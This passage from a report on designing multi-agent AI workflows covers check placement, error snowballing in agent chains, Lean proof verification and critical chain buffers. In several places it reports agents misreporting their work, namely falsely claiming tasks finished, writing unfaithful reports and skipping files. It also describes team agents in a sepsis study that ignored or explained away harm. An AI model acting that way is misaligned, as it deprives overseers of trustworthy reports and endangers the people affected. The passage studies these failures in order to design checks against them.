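The first agent would also have a longer job, and the experiments by Zhao and by Sinha and colleagues suggest that a long context and its own earlier mistakes could make it less accurate. It would also test its own work using the same misreading of the tax rule. Anthropic makes an exception for testing because a separate tester can try out a finished product without knowing how it was made. A separate tester would add one handoff to the release, lowering the share with no distortion to 91%, and would be worth adding if it caught more errors than the handoff introduced. To catch the tax error, the tester would need the customer's original request.

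Speed is a weaker reason to use several agents than it seems. Anthropic warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall because they do much more computing, and sees thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel work. Smyth and colleagues' file reviews support the point about thoroughness, since agents covered more of the files when they had to delegate. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that a subagent's real value is what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. That argument draws on a single incident, but it explains why a subagent can be worthwhile even when nothing runs in parallel.

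Some jobs seem to benefit from very large teams of agents. In November 2026, Anthropic described 1,000 agents, built on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal proofs suit large teams because a computer can check each piece before other agents build on it. Most delegated work has no such check, so a mistake in a shared database could mislead every agent that reads it.

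The right number of agents also changes as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated. A subagent that once relieved an overloaded orchestrator may later add a handoff without any benefit.

A 2026 Anthropic workshop reworked an inventory assistant that had grown in this way. According to Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026), the assistant had a prompt of about 400 lines, too many tools, and subagents whose work was hard to inspect. The instructor replaced most of this with skills (instructions that an agent loads when it needs them) and code the agent could run itself, and kept one separate agent where isolation still mattered. Participants ran tests after every change to see which results changed, so they could tell whether removing a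 subagent had removed a source of errors or a safeguard.

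## Where to place checks and what they should examine

An agent that checks other agents' work is worth having only if it saves more than it costs. A check tests a result or report before later work may rely on it, and its expected value is:

value of a check = p × d × S − C − (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance that an error is present, d is the chance that the check catches it, and S is the cost saved by catching it now instead of later or never. C is the cost of running the check. f is the chance that the check flags sound work, and F is the cost of dealing with that false alarm. The escape probability, the chance that an error passes the check unnoticed, is 1 − d.

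### Early and late checks in the six-task release

Suppose the specification agent misreads the customer's request in 10% of releases, as it did with the tax rule. Another agent can compare the specification with the original request in half an hour. It catches 80% of misreadings but also objects to 5% of sound specifications, and each false objection wastes an hour. If a misreading reaches the customer, the agents must redo all six tasks, which takes 17 hours, and someone must spend another 20 hours correcting bills.

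The orchestrator could schedule this comparison right after the specification or after testing.

| | After the specification | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the error reaches the customer (hours) | 37 | 37 |
| Cost of fixing an error found here | 2 | 17 |
| Saving per error caught (S) | 35 | 20 |
| Expected saving (p × d × S) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Cost of the check and false alarms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
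| Value of the check | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The early check is worth about twice as much as the late one, which is useful only because it goes back to the customer's request. The release's tests follow the misread specification, so their d is zero for this error, and running them again would only waste resources.

But a late check can also catch errors from the other five tasks. If each task has a 10% chance of introducing an error of its own, 47% of releases contain at least one, so a check after testing is clearly worthwhile. The orchestrator then has to decide which earlier checks to add. The next table shows how much work each one would save if the final check happens anyway.

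| Task with the error | Hours redone if found at once | Hours redone if found after testing | Saving if the final check is perfect | Saving if it misses 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| Database | 3 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Server code | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Interface | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Integration | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Testing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Under the same assumptions about time and error rates as before, an early check has to save 6.8 hours per error caught to make up for the time it takes. If the final check is perfect, only the checks on the specification and the database save enough, and the database check barely does. If the final check misses one error in five, checks on the server code and the interface also become barely worthwhile. Checks on tasks with greater reach save more time, so reach is a reasonable guide to where to check first when nobody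 has better estimates.

A check can stop being worthwhile as agents improve. If the specification is wrong in only 1% of releases, then in 1,000 releases the early check catches 8 misreadings and raises about 50 false alarms. The check then costs more than it saves, even if there is no final check. People who see about six false alarms for every real one may also start to ignore them.

Checks also take time. Half an hour spent checking the specification delays the release by half an hour because the specification is on the critical path, but checking the interface causes no delay because it has two hours of float. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the delay by running checks in parallel with the work. Later agents continue while a monitor examines the result. If the monitor detects an error with high confidence, the system returns to a saved state and redoes the step. Only agents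 that trial runs identify as risky get a monitor.

In the release, the database and interface agents would start at hour 2 as planned. If the check found a problem, as it does in about one release in eight, each would throw away half an hour of work. Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.5% over other methods, but their tests were short (arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, small programs and single sentences), so redoing a step took little work. Starting early is riskier when an agent sends emails or deletes files before the check finishes.

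### What factories worked out about inspection

Manufacturers studied the same problem in the 1960s. Each stage of production can introduce a defect, and the manufacturer has to decide where to inspect and how many items to inspect there. In 1964, Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* that, under fairly general conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item at a given point or none. Two years later, White reached a similar result for batches of items in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*.

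The reason is that each inspection costs the same and prevents the same expected damage. If inspecting one item is worthwhile, so is inspecting the next. In symbols, if the manufacturer inspects a share x of the items:

cost = x × cost per inspected item + (1 − x) × expected damage per uninspected item

This is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at 0 or 1. An orchestrator that delegates 500 similar file translations should therefore check all of them or none, unless it can tell which ones are riskier, in which case it should check all the risky ones. This holds only if the error rate is already known. With a new model it isn't, so checking a sample of the first outputs can be worthwhile just to learn the rate.

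Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, treated the remaining choice as a shortest-route problem. The distance between any two inspection points is the cost of inspecting at the second if the last inspection was at the first. The cheapest plan is then the shortest route from the start of the line to the end. In Trippi's examples, the location of the inspections had little effect on the total cost, so a plan based on rough estimates did nearly as well as the best one.

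Trippi assumed that inspectors never miss a defect, which is far from true of language models. Eppen and Hurst dropped that assumption in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) and found that the best policy becomes less simple, though it usually still divides cases cleanly into those to inspect and those to let through. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* distinguishes inspectors with a known, constant error rate from erratic ones. A reviewing agent is probably closer to erratic, since its d can change with the model, the prompt and the length of the material.

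A check can also fail for the same reason as the work it examines. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a choice between an automatic test that uses few resources and an independent reviewer that uses many. The test relies on a tool that the working agents also use, and nobody can see directly whether that tool has degraded. The automatic test is the better choice while the tool works, but once the tool degrades, both the work and the test become unreliable. The analysis is purely mathematical. In practice, the same problem could arise if a test program reads prices from the same faulty database as the server code, because the two would agree on the wrong prices.

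Factories also have defects that become impossible to find. Trippi mentions assemblies that are simple to test until the outer casing goes on.

### When errors become harder to find

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, from a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, Singh and Pawar looked for the same effect in text. They arranged four agents in a chain that turned company filings into short reports. The Researcher, the only agent that worked from the filings, extracted figures. The Analyst calculated changes and ratios from those figures, the Writer turned the results into a few paragraphs, and the Reviewer checked that the paragraphs were internally consistent.

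Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions and planted 346 errors just after the Researcher's step. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their illustration, Boeing's costs change from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the Writer attributes the increase to supply chains. A reader of the finished report would have to trace the explanation back to the percentage, and the percentage back to the cost figure, to find the error.

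After each step, they looked for the errors both with a GPT-4o judge that was given only the text and with a simple program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output of | Judge | Comparison with reference values | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

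Some of this decline may have occurred because later agents left out many of the numbers, and a judge can't flag a number that is missing. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with a different model and no checks, the false value was still present in 96.8% of cases after the Researcher but only 65.9% after the Writer.

Better judges detected more errors at the first step, with rates ranging from 51.4% for an old Llama model to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. All four models tested caught false percentages more often than false dollar amounts. A cost figure that is 15% too high looks plausible to a reader who doesn't have the filing.

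### Why 16.2% against 58.4% is not a fair comparison

In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain with no check, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. All checks used the comparison program.

| | No check | One check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
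| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They concluded that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify." The experiment doesn't show this, because the end check could only flag errors after the last agent had finished, while the checks at the handoffs passed the correct values to the next agent. The end check therefore couldn't reduce the number of errors in the report, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably noise. A fair test would let the end check send the report back with the same corrections. That might well remove most of the errors, although the agents would have to repeat up to three steps.

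The checks also had access to the right answers, which few real systems have. In the detection experiment, the reference values even included the Researcher's output from before the errors were planted. An orchestrator could get part of this benefit by keeping the source documents attached to each number. Otherwise, it would have to rely on something like the judge, which missed 28% of the errors even at the first step.

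With reference values, three checks added only about 0.9 seconds, and only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. In 87 of the 266, however, the next agent removed the false number without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report. The quality score was 0.23 lower than with no check, and Singh and Pawar think these gaps explain the drop. But the score also differs by 0.28 between the first two columns, where the check can't have changed the report, so the drop may mean little.

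### Repeated checks miss the same errors

Singh and Pawar calculate escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% for the three checks. If the checks missed errors independently, the share that got past all of them would be:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The actual share was 23.1%, more than twice as high. Singh and Pawar compare 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived to the final report. That is a different quantity, because some errors escaped every check but disappeared when a later agent dropped the number.

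The counts behind these percentages show what happened.

| Check after | Errors flagged (of 346) | Share of all errors | Errors still present | Flagged, as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 261 | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 179 | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 37 | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |
| Any of the three | 266 | 76.9% | – | – |

The first check missed 85 errors. The later checks would have found about 48 of these if they had been independent of the first, but they found 5. Singh and Pawar mention unusual number formats as a cause of misses. This would explain the overlap, because a program that can't read a number at the first handoff probably can't read it at the second either.

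The last column also weakens the claim that errors become almost impossible to catch by the end. The third check flagged few errors mainly because few were left. It flagged 43% of those, so detection did get worse, but much less than the 89.3% escape probability suggests.

The later checks found almost nothing new, but they may have helped by flagging earlier errors again. At least 158 of the 261 errors flagged at the first handoff still appeared in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst often ignored the correction or repeated the false number beside the right one. The later checks flagged most of these errors again. Singh and Pawar advise developers with a small budget to invest in the first handoff, but they never ran the chain with only that check, so nobody knows how much of the improvement it would have produced alone.

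Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together let 4% through if their misses are unrelated, and 20% if they miss the same errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies shared blind spots as a general weakness of stacked checks and warns of diminishing returns from adding more. In the release, showing the customer an example bill would be a much better second check than asking the same model to reread the specification.

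*ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of difference into a system for long web searches, where no program can confirm the answer. An agent first checks its own finding, and other agents then review it on a shared board. Before the final answer, the system normally requires approval from one agent that took part in the search and one that only reviewed, so that the two have seen different evidence. A failed check reopens the search instead of just rejecting the answer. This matters because, on one benchmark, the right answer had already turned up in 58% of the runs that GPT-5 got wrong.

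The system answered 82.6% of 830 questions correctly, and removing these checks lowered its accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. However, Yoon and colleagues report that a run with the checks used more than four times as many tokens as a run without them, and that a simple vote over three unchecked runs recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

### Report, record, product and proof

A check's d depends largely on what the check examines.

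| Evidence | Question it can answer | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Is the account complete and consistent? | Any false claim that sounds plausible |
| The record of its actions | Did the agent do the work it describes? | Careful work based on a wrong assumption |
| The product itself | Does the result behave as it should? | Cases nobody tries, and mistakes the test shares |
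| A formal proof | Does a stated property hold in every case? | A statement that doesn't match the request |

An agent's report on its own work is the easiest evidence to get but the weakest, because the agent that made the mistake also wrote the report. In Advani's experiments, the judges gave unfinished work more credit when the agent sounded confident.

A record of the agent's actions is better to check than the agent's own report, provided that software keeps the record and the agent can't edit it. FaithDetector, which compares reports with records, caught 87% of unfaithful claims. But this comparison would show no discrepancy for the agent that misread the tax rule, because it read the request, wrote the specification and accurately reported doing both.

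Examining the product avoids relying on the agent's account of it. If an agent tries to process a refund, it will find that the refund table is missing, regardless of what the database agent reported. Such a test takes more work, since someone has to choose the cases and run them, and it covers only those cases.

For most questions about correctness, each kind of evidence in the table is stronger than the one above it. Claims about thoroughness are an exception, because only the record shows whether an agent read all 500 files.

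### What an exact checker permits

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians increasingly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

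An exact checker can verify work that is too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They didn't need to know which agents wrote which parts, how often those agents had failed, or what they had reported. Without an exact checker, work of that length would almost certainly contain errors, even if each step were 99.9% reliable. With one, someone still has to spend time replacing a wrong step, but the error can't get into the finished proof.

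The certification also shows how to guard against shared blind spots. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results for all 175,187 files of the proof. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it, and the communities ran them on an inert copy so that no code hidden in the proof could interfere. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains why one checker isn't enough. Earlier in the year, AI models had become good at finding bugs in such programs, and many turned up in Lean's own checker and in others. Checkers written by different programmers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, also comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof.

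None of this establishes that the computer checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero makes the statement false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it.

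Checked code can prove something other than the result it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. But an orchestrator that treated "comes with checked Lean code" as "proved" would have marked about one in eight of these theorems as complete based on a proof of something else.

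People still have to check that the statement matches the intention, and the difficulty varies. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Lean's standard library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's proof matched it. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to examine about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully.

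Outside mathematics, most tasks have no formal statement. Developers can apply related methods to an agent's plan instead of its product, but the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a limit of 5 to 30 actions for one such method. Another handles workflows of 5,000 steps in under a second, but only for a single agent. In the release, a formal proof could show that the server code calculates every bill exactly as the specification requires, but every bill would still be wrong because the specification is based on the misread tax rule.

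### Who does the checking

All of this assumes that some agent carries out the check, which is less likely in teams. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals more successfully than single agents but paid less attention to ethics and safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the cause.

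One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. All the agents ran on the same model.

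Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's performance in teams on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in teams on another.

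To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it caused harm, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Their agents tended to stay within their own assignments, and some that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

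They then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each one improved the safety score over the ordinary team's, averaged over models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours statistically account for.

| Arrangement | Sepsis: improvement (points) | Sepsis: share accounted for | News: improvement (points) | News: share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 | 16% |
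| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 | 13% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 | – |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 | 1% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 | 23% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, stated the safety requirements. The combination worked best on both tasks. The document hardly changed how often agents tested anything, so it probably helped by making them more cautious in their own parts.

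Ordinary review was not reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

The sepsis results support the explanation much better than the news results, where the three behaviours account for little of the gap. Even for sepsis, the percentages don't prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the arrangements but not the testing and fixing. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome. Teams had to balance catching sepsis cases against saving money, so a team that caught fewer cases may have chosen to save money rather than failed to check. All five models came from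 Anthropic.

The release has the same gap in responsibility, since no agent has the job of comparing the finished product with what the customer asked for. By analogy with the safety lead, the orchestrator could give that job to one agent, along with the original request and permission to change the work of the other five.

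## Reserves of time and budget

An agent that finds a fault in the finished product can repair it only if some time and budget remain. Planners usually build such reserves into individual tasks, for instance by allowing 4 days for a job that will probably take 2. In the 1997 business novel *Critical Chain*, Eliyahu Goldratt argued that this wastes most of the reserve, and that the whole project should share one reserve instead.

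### How critical chain scheduling works

Herroelen and Leus (2000), in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, describe the method that Goldratt proposed:

1. Planners estimate each task at the duration it has a 50% chance of meeting, instead of the usual 80% to 90%.
2. They find the critical chain, which is the longest sequence of tasks when waits for shared people and machines count as well as waits for results.
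3. They place a project buffer at the end of the chain to protect the promised date.
4. They place a smaller feeding buffer wherever a side chain joins the critical chain.
5. They drop the due dates of single tasks, so that each task on the chain starts as soon as the one before it finishes.

If the hours in the six-task release are 50% estimates, the critical chain takes 12 hours. The usual rule makes each buffer half as long as the chain it protects, so the project buffer is 6 hours and the orchestrator promises the release for hour 18. The interface needs a feeding buffer of 2.5 hours but has only 2 hours of float, so integration would have to wait until hour 9.5. Under this method, that half-hour gap counts as extra protection, so the project buffer shrinks by the same amount.

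Trietsch (2005), in *Why a Critical Path By Any Other Name Would Smell Less Sweet?*, advises against such gaps because they are certain to lose time, while the delay they guard against may never happen. On this advice, integration would start as soon as both its inputs were ready, and any extra protection would go into the project buffer.

### Why pooling works

Suppose nine tasks follow one another, and each has an even chance of finishing within 2 days and a good chance of finishing within 4. A cautious planner would allow 4 days for each, or 36 in total, of which 18 are margin. *Critical chain buffer sizing* describes Goldratt's rule, which is to halve the cautious estimates and add a buffer half as long as the shortened chain. That makes 18 days of work and 9 of buffer.

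Another common rule adds up the squares of the margins and takes the square root:

buffer = √(2² + 2² + … + 2²) = √(9 × 4) = 6 days

Nine tasks with separate margins totaling 18 days can share one 6-day buffer instead, because they rarely all run late together. If their delays are unrelated, early and late finishes partly cancel out. The uncertainty in the total time then grows only with the square root of the number of tasks, so a chain four times as long needs a buffer twice as large.

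The saving shrinks if the tasks tend to run late together. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, and there are n tasks with equal margins:

buffer = margin × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between tasks | Buffer for 9 tasks (days) | Buffer for 100 tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 111 |
| 1 | 18 | 200 |

Pooling saves nothing at a correlation of 1. Long chains are especially sensitive to correlation, since a correlation of only 0.1 more than triples the buffer for 100 tasks.

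Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, present field data suggesting that task times are usually correlated. They model this with a single factor for each project that multiplies the duration of every task, so adding more tasks doesn't average it out.

Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, show what can happen when planners ignore such a factor. For nine real projects, they calculated the dates that each would have had a 90% chance of meeting if task times were independent. Eight of the nine would have missed those dates, though mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic. Five other projects give clearer evidence of correlation, because optimism mattered less there. Two of them had total task times so short, and one a total so long, that each had less than a 1% chance of occurring if task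 times were independent.

An orchestrator can look for a shared factor among its subagents by checking its own logs for slow runs that coincide.

### Buffer use as a warning

Managers can also use a shared buffer to track a project's progress. They compare finished tasks with the plan and work out how much of the buffer the delays have used. *Critical Chain Project Scheduling* (Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester, 2001) describes three zones: green, where nobody needs to act; yellow, where managers prepare a response; and red, where they carry it out.

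Using half the buffer is more worrying early in a project than late, so the share of buffer used is more informative when compared with the share of the chain completed. The table shows this for the nine tasks with a 6-day buffer.

| Tasks finished | Chain completed | Days late | Buffer spent | Days late at the end, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 3 | 50% | 9 |
| 6 | 67% | 3 | 50% | 4.5 |

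After three tasks, the project is on course to overrun its buffer by 3 days. After six, the same delay is affordable.

Trietsch objects that if the buffer's size is arbitrary, so is the share of it used. A 3-day delay uses half of a 6-day buffer but only 27% of an 11-day one, so the same delay could be rated yellow in one plan and green in the other. Herroelen and colleagues prefer to recalculate the buffer during the project, using information from finished tasks.

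The signal fails if a progress report is false. For example, the agent on the fifth task might report on day 12, 2 days later than planned, that it is done when it has left out 3 days of work.

| | As reported | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Buffer needed so far | 2 of 6 days (33%) | 5 of 6 days (83%) |

The orchestrator should be acting, but the project looks healthy to it. If the agent on the eighth task discovers the gap, and half of the sixth and seventh tasks then need redoing, the project loses 5 more days at once. That brings the total delay to 7 days, which exceeds the buffer, and the orchestrator has had no earlier warning.

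A false report of an early finish is worse still, because under critical chain scheduling an early finish adds time back to the buffer. If an agent skips half of a two-day task and reports it done after one day, the project appears to have gained a day. An orchestrator can avoid this by waiting until a task has passed a check before updating the buffer.

### Objections and replies

Herroelen and Leus simulated the method on 110 standard scheduling problems with 7 to 50 tasks each. They found that the half-the-chain rule can seriously overestimate the buffer a project needs. The rule would give a two-year project a one-year buffer, which could lose a company the contract. The square-root rule's advantage grew with project size, but the simulation apparently drew each task's duration independently, which favours that rule. *An investigation of buffer sizing techniques in critical chain scheduling*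 later tested two new methods of sizing feeding buffers on the same problems. One accounts for scarce resources and the other for the complexity of the network, and both produced smaller buffers.

A buffer can also be too small, because Goldratt recommends planning with the median, the duration a task has an even chance of meeting. Some tasks take much longer than the median, which makes the average higher than the median, and only averages add up correctly along a chain. In Trietsch and Baker's field data, the standard deviation of task times was typically about as large as the average. If task times vary that much and follow a lognormal distribution (a common model), a task with a median of 2 days takes 2.8 days on average. The nine tasks then take about 25.5 days on average, but the plan allows 24, including the 6-day buffer. Even with independent tasks, the project would have only about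 an even chance of finishing on time.

Goldratt's followers and their critics also disagree about when to replan. His followers advise keeping the original critical chain unless the project is in serious trouble, because frequent changes distract the team. One of them, Lawrence Leach, compares replanning to moving a funnel every time a marble dropped through it misses a target, which makes the aim worse. Herroelen and colleagues answer that the comparison fails because each task in a project is done only once, and each result changes what remains to be done. In the simulations, regular replanning made projects significantly shorter. An orchestrator has even less reason to keep an outdated plan, since it can recalculate a schedule in seconds and has no staff to distract. Interrupting agents mid-task would still waste effort, however.

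Feeding buffers can also fail to give a warning. In one of Herroelen and colleagues' examples, a small delay uses less than a third of a feeding buffer, so nobody acts. But the late task holds a resource that a second task needs, so the second task delays the critical chain. Subagents that share one test machine could cause the same problem.

According to Trietsch, Goldratt usually replied to critics that the method works. He told Cabanis-Brewin, in an interview in *So...so what??*, that the important thing was that people were debating these issues. *Teaching Critical Chain Project Management* accepts that companies have used the method successfully, but recommends it to students because it encourages critical thinking, not because of any formal proof. *Critical chain project management*, a review of the research, concludes that the method is still under investigation. Trietsch finds most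 of its parts in earlier work, some from the 1960s, but credits Goldratt with combining them into a package that managers would use.

### Do people waste their margins?

The case for removing margins from single tasks depends partly on the claim that people tend to use up the extra time. NC State (2013) quotes the engineer Min Liu on "student syndrome", the habit of leaving work until just before it is due. Liu says that if a foreman expects a job to take three days but allows four, it will probably take four. Pinto's *Some constraints on the theory of constraints* adds that people who finish early keep quiet because they fear managers will cut their next estimate.

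The evidence for large, wasted margins is weak. According to *Five behaviors that can reduce schedule risk*, many project managers don't believe that 40% to 50% of their estimates is safety margin, and some tasks, such as waiting for paint to dry, can't go faster. Trietsch and Baker found no field data set in which estimates were too long on average. The blog Shape of Code reports a failed search for a rigorous paper on Parkinson's law in projects (the idea that work expands to fill the time available).

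People may instead finish early and report that they finished on time. Baker and Trietsch consider this a simpler explanation in their *Research Notes for Appendix A* (2010), and their early results, from small data sets, support it. No task was recorded as early in the nine projects they had used to test due dates. In records from a housing project, an unusually large number of tasks took exactly the estimated time. After they corrected for these tasks and for rounding, the remaining durations fitted a lognormal distribution. Tighter estimates would help if work expands to fill the time available, but could make people more secretive if they are hiding early finishes to protect future estimates.

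A subagent normally hands over its result when it stops, and software can start the next task immediately. The subagent doesn't need to protect its future time estimates from being cut, so hidden early finishes should be a much smaller problem in a delegation chain than in a construction company.

### What agents can do with a reserve

A reserve lets an orchestrator retry a failed task, run a check, repair what the check finds or wait for a provider to recover from an outage. These use time and tokens in different proportions. Waiting takes time but hardly any tokens, while three parallel attempts at a task use three times the tokens but little extra time. A second attempt at the interface might fit within its float without delaying completion, but it would still use tokens. A token reserve therefore has to cover every task, not just those on the critical chain. Tokens, like money, are gone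 once used, and Herroelen and Leus point out that critical chain writings don't discuss resources of this kind.

Pooling reserves can save tokens as well as time. Suppose 20 subagents each have a 10% chance of failing and needing one retry, which always succeeds. Reserving a retry for each subagent would take 20 spare attempts. If the failures are independent, a shared reserve of 4 is enough 96% of the time. If the subagents always fail together, for example because they share a faulty brief, the reserve goes unused in 90% of runs and is 16 attempts short in the other 10%.

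Agents can also spend too much on a task that will never succeed. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* warns that an agent that chooses its own next step may retry indefinitely. Of the 70 open-source agent projects it surveyed, 42 use agents of this kind. The paper proposes a fixed order of responses to failure: a limited number of retries, then a local change to the plan, and only then a new plan. It reports no experiments to support this proposal.

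Little direct evidence exists on whether agents use up the reserves they receive, as people supposedly do. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, most runs skipped files that the agents had room to read, which suggests the opposite problem. More budget would probably not have helped agents that stopped before they ran out. If a subagent finishes far below its expected budget, the orchestrator may have reason to check the work, whereas in critical chain scheduling the early finish would count as a gain.

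### Schedulers for agent workflows

*Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how to schedule many agents that share one system with limited capacity for running a model. Each agent alternates between model turns, which produce text, and tool use. Most software submits a turn as soon as the turn is ready. When the system is busy, submitted turns pile up, and the scheduler can no longer reorder them if a more urgent turn arrives.

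Their scheduler holds turns back and decides which to submit next and how much unfinished work to allow in the system. It aims to reduce both the average completion time and the average for the slowest jobs. A turn's priority is:

priority = urgency of the job ÷ estimated work in the turn

A job becomes more urgent when it has taken longer than most others. For example, if the scheduler gives equal weight to the average completion time of all jobs and the average for the slowest 5%, a job becomes 21 times as urgent when it passes into the slowest 5%. The scheduler runs its next turn before any ordinary job's turn, unless the ordinary job's turn needs at most a twenty-first as much work.

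When the system was busy, the scheduler cut the 95th-percentile job completion time by up to 71.4%. Under light load, it performed about as well as immediate submission. Feng and colleagues tested it by replaying recorded runs of programming agents, so the scheduler could change when work happened but not whether the results were right.

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (Ismayilov, 2026) assigns agents to rented computers, balancing finish time, cost and how fully the computers are used. Its scheduling model describes each agent by how quickly the language model responds, how much text it produces and how long its tools take, but doesn't measure whether the agent's answer is correct. The number of revision tasks is fixed in advance, so finding a serious error can't add work to the schedule.

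Such schedulers can free up time for checks and repairs, but someone still has to decide to spend it that way. A scheduler that measures only speed and cost would treat a check as a delay.

### Silent errors leave the reserve unspent

A time reserve helps with a silent error only if a check reveals the error so that the work can be redone. In the six-task release, the misread tax rule goes undetected and uses none of the 6-hour project buffer, so a larger buffer would make no difference.

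Now suppose the orchestrator adds the half-hour comparison with the customer's request, and the comparison catches the misreading.

| When the check happens | Corrected release | Delay (hours) | Within the 6-hour buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the specification | Hour 14.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| After testing | Hour 24.5 | 12.5 | No |

The early check leaves 3.5 hours for other problems. After the late check, the agents have to repeat the whole 12-hour schedule, so the orchestrator must miss the promised date or release a product with a known error.

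Checks also make a project look worse on the buffer measure, since fixing each error they catch uses some of the reserve. An orchestrator that compared two teams of agents only by their remaining buffer would favour the team that checked less.

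## Repeated attempts, voting and saved states

An orchestrator with tokens to spare can give the same task to several agents and use the answer most of them agree on, so one wrong agent doesn't spoil the result. Voting can remove silent errors even when nobody knows the right answer, if the agents don't all make the same mistake.

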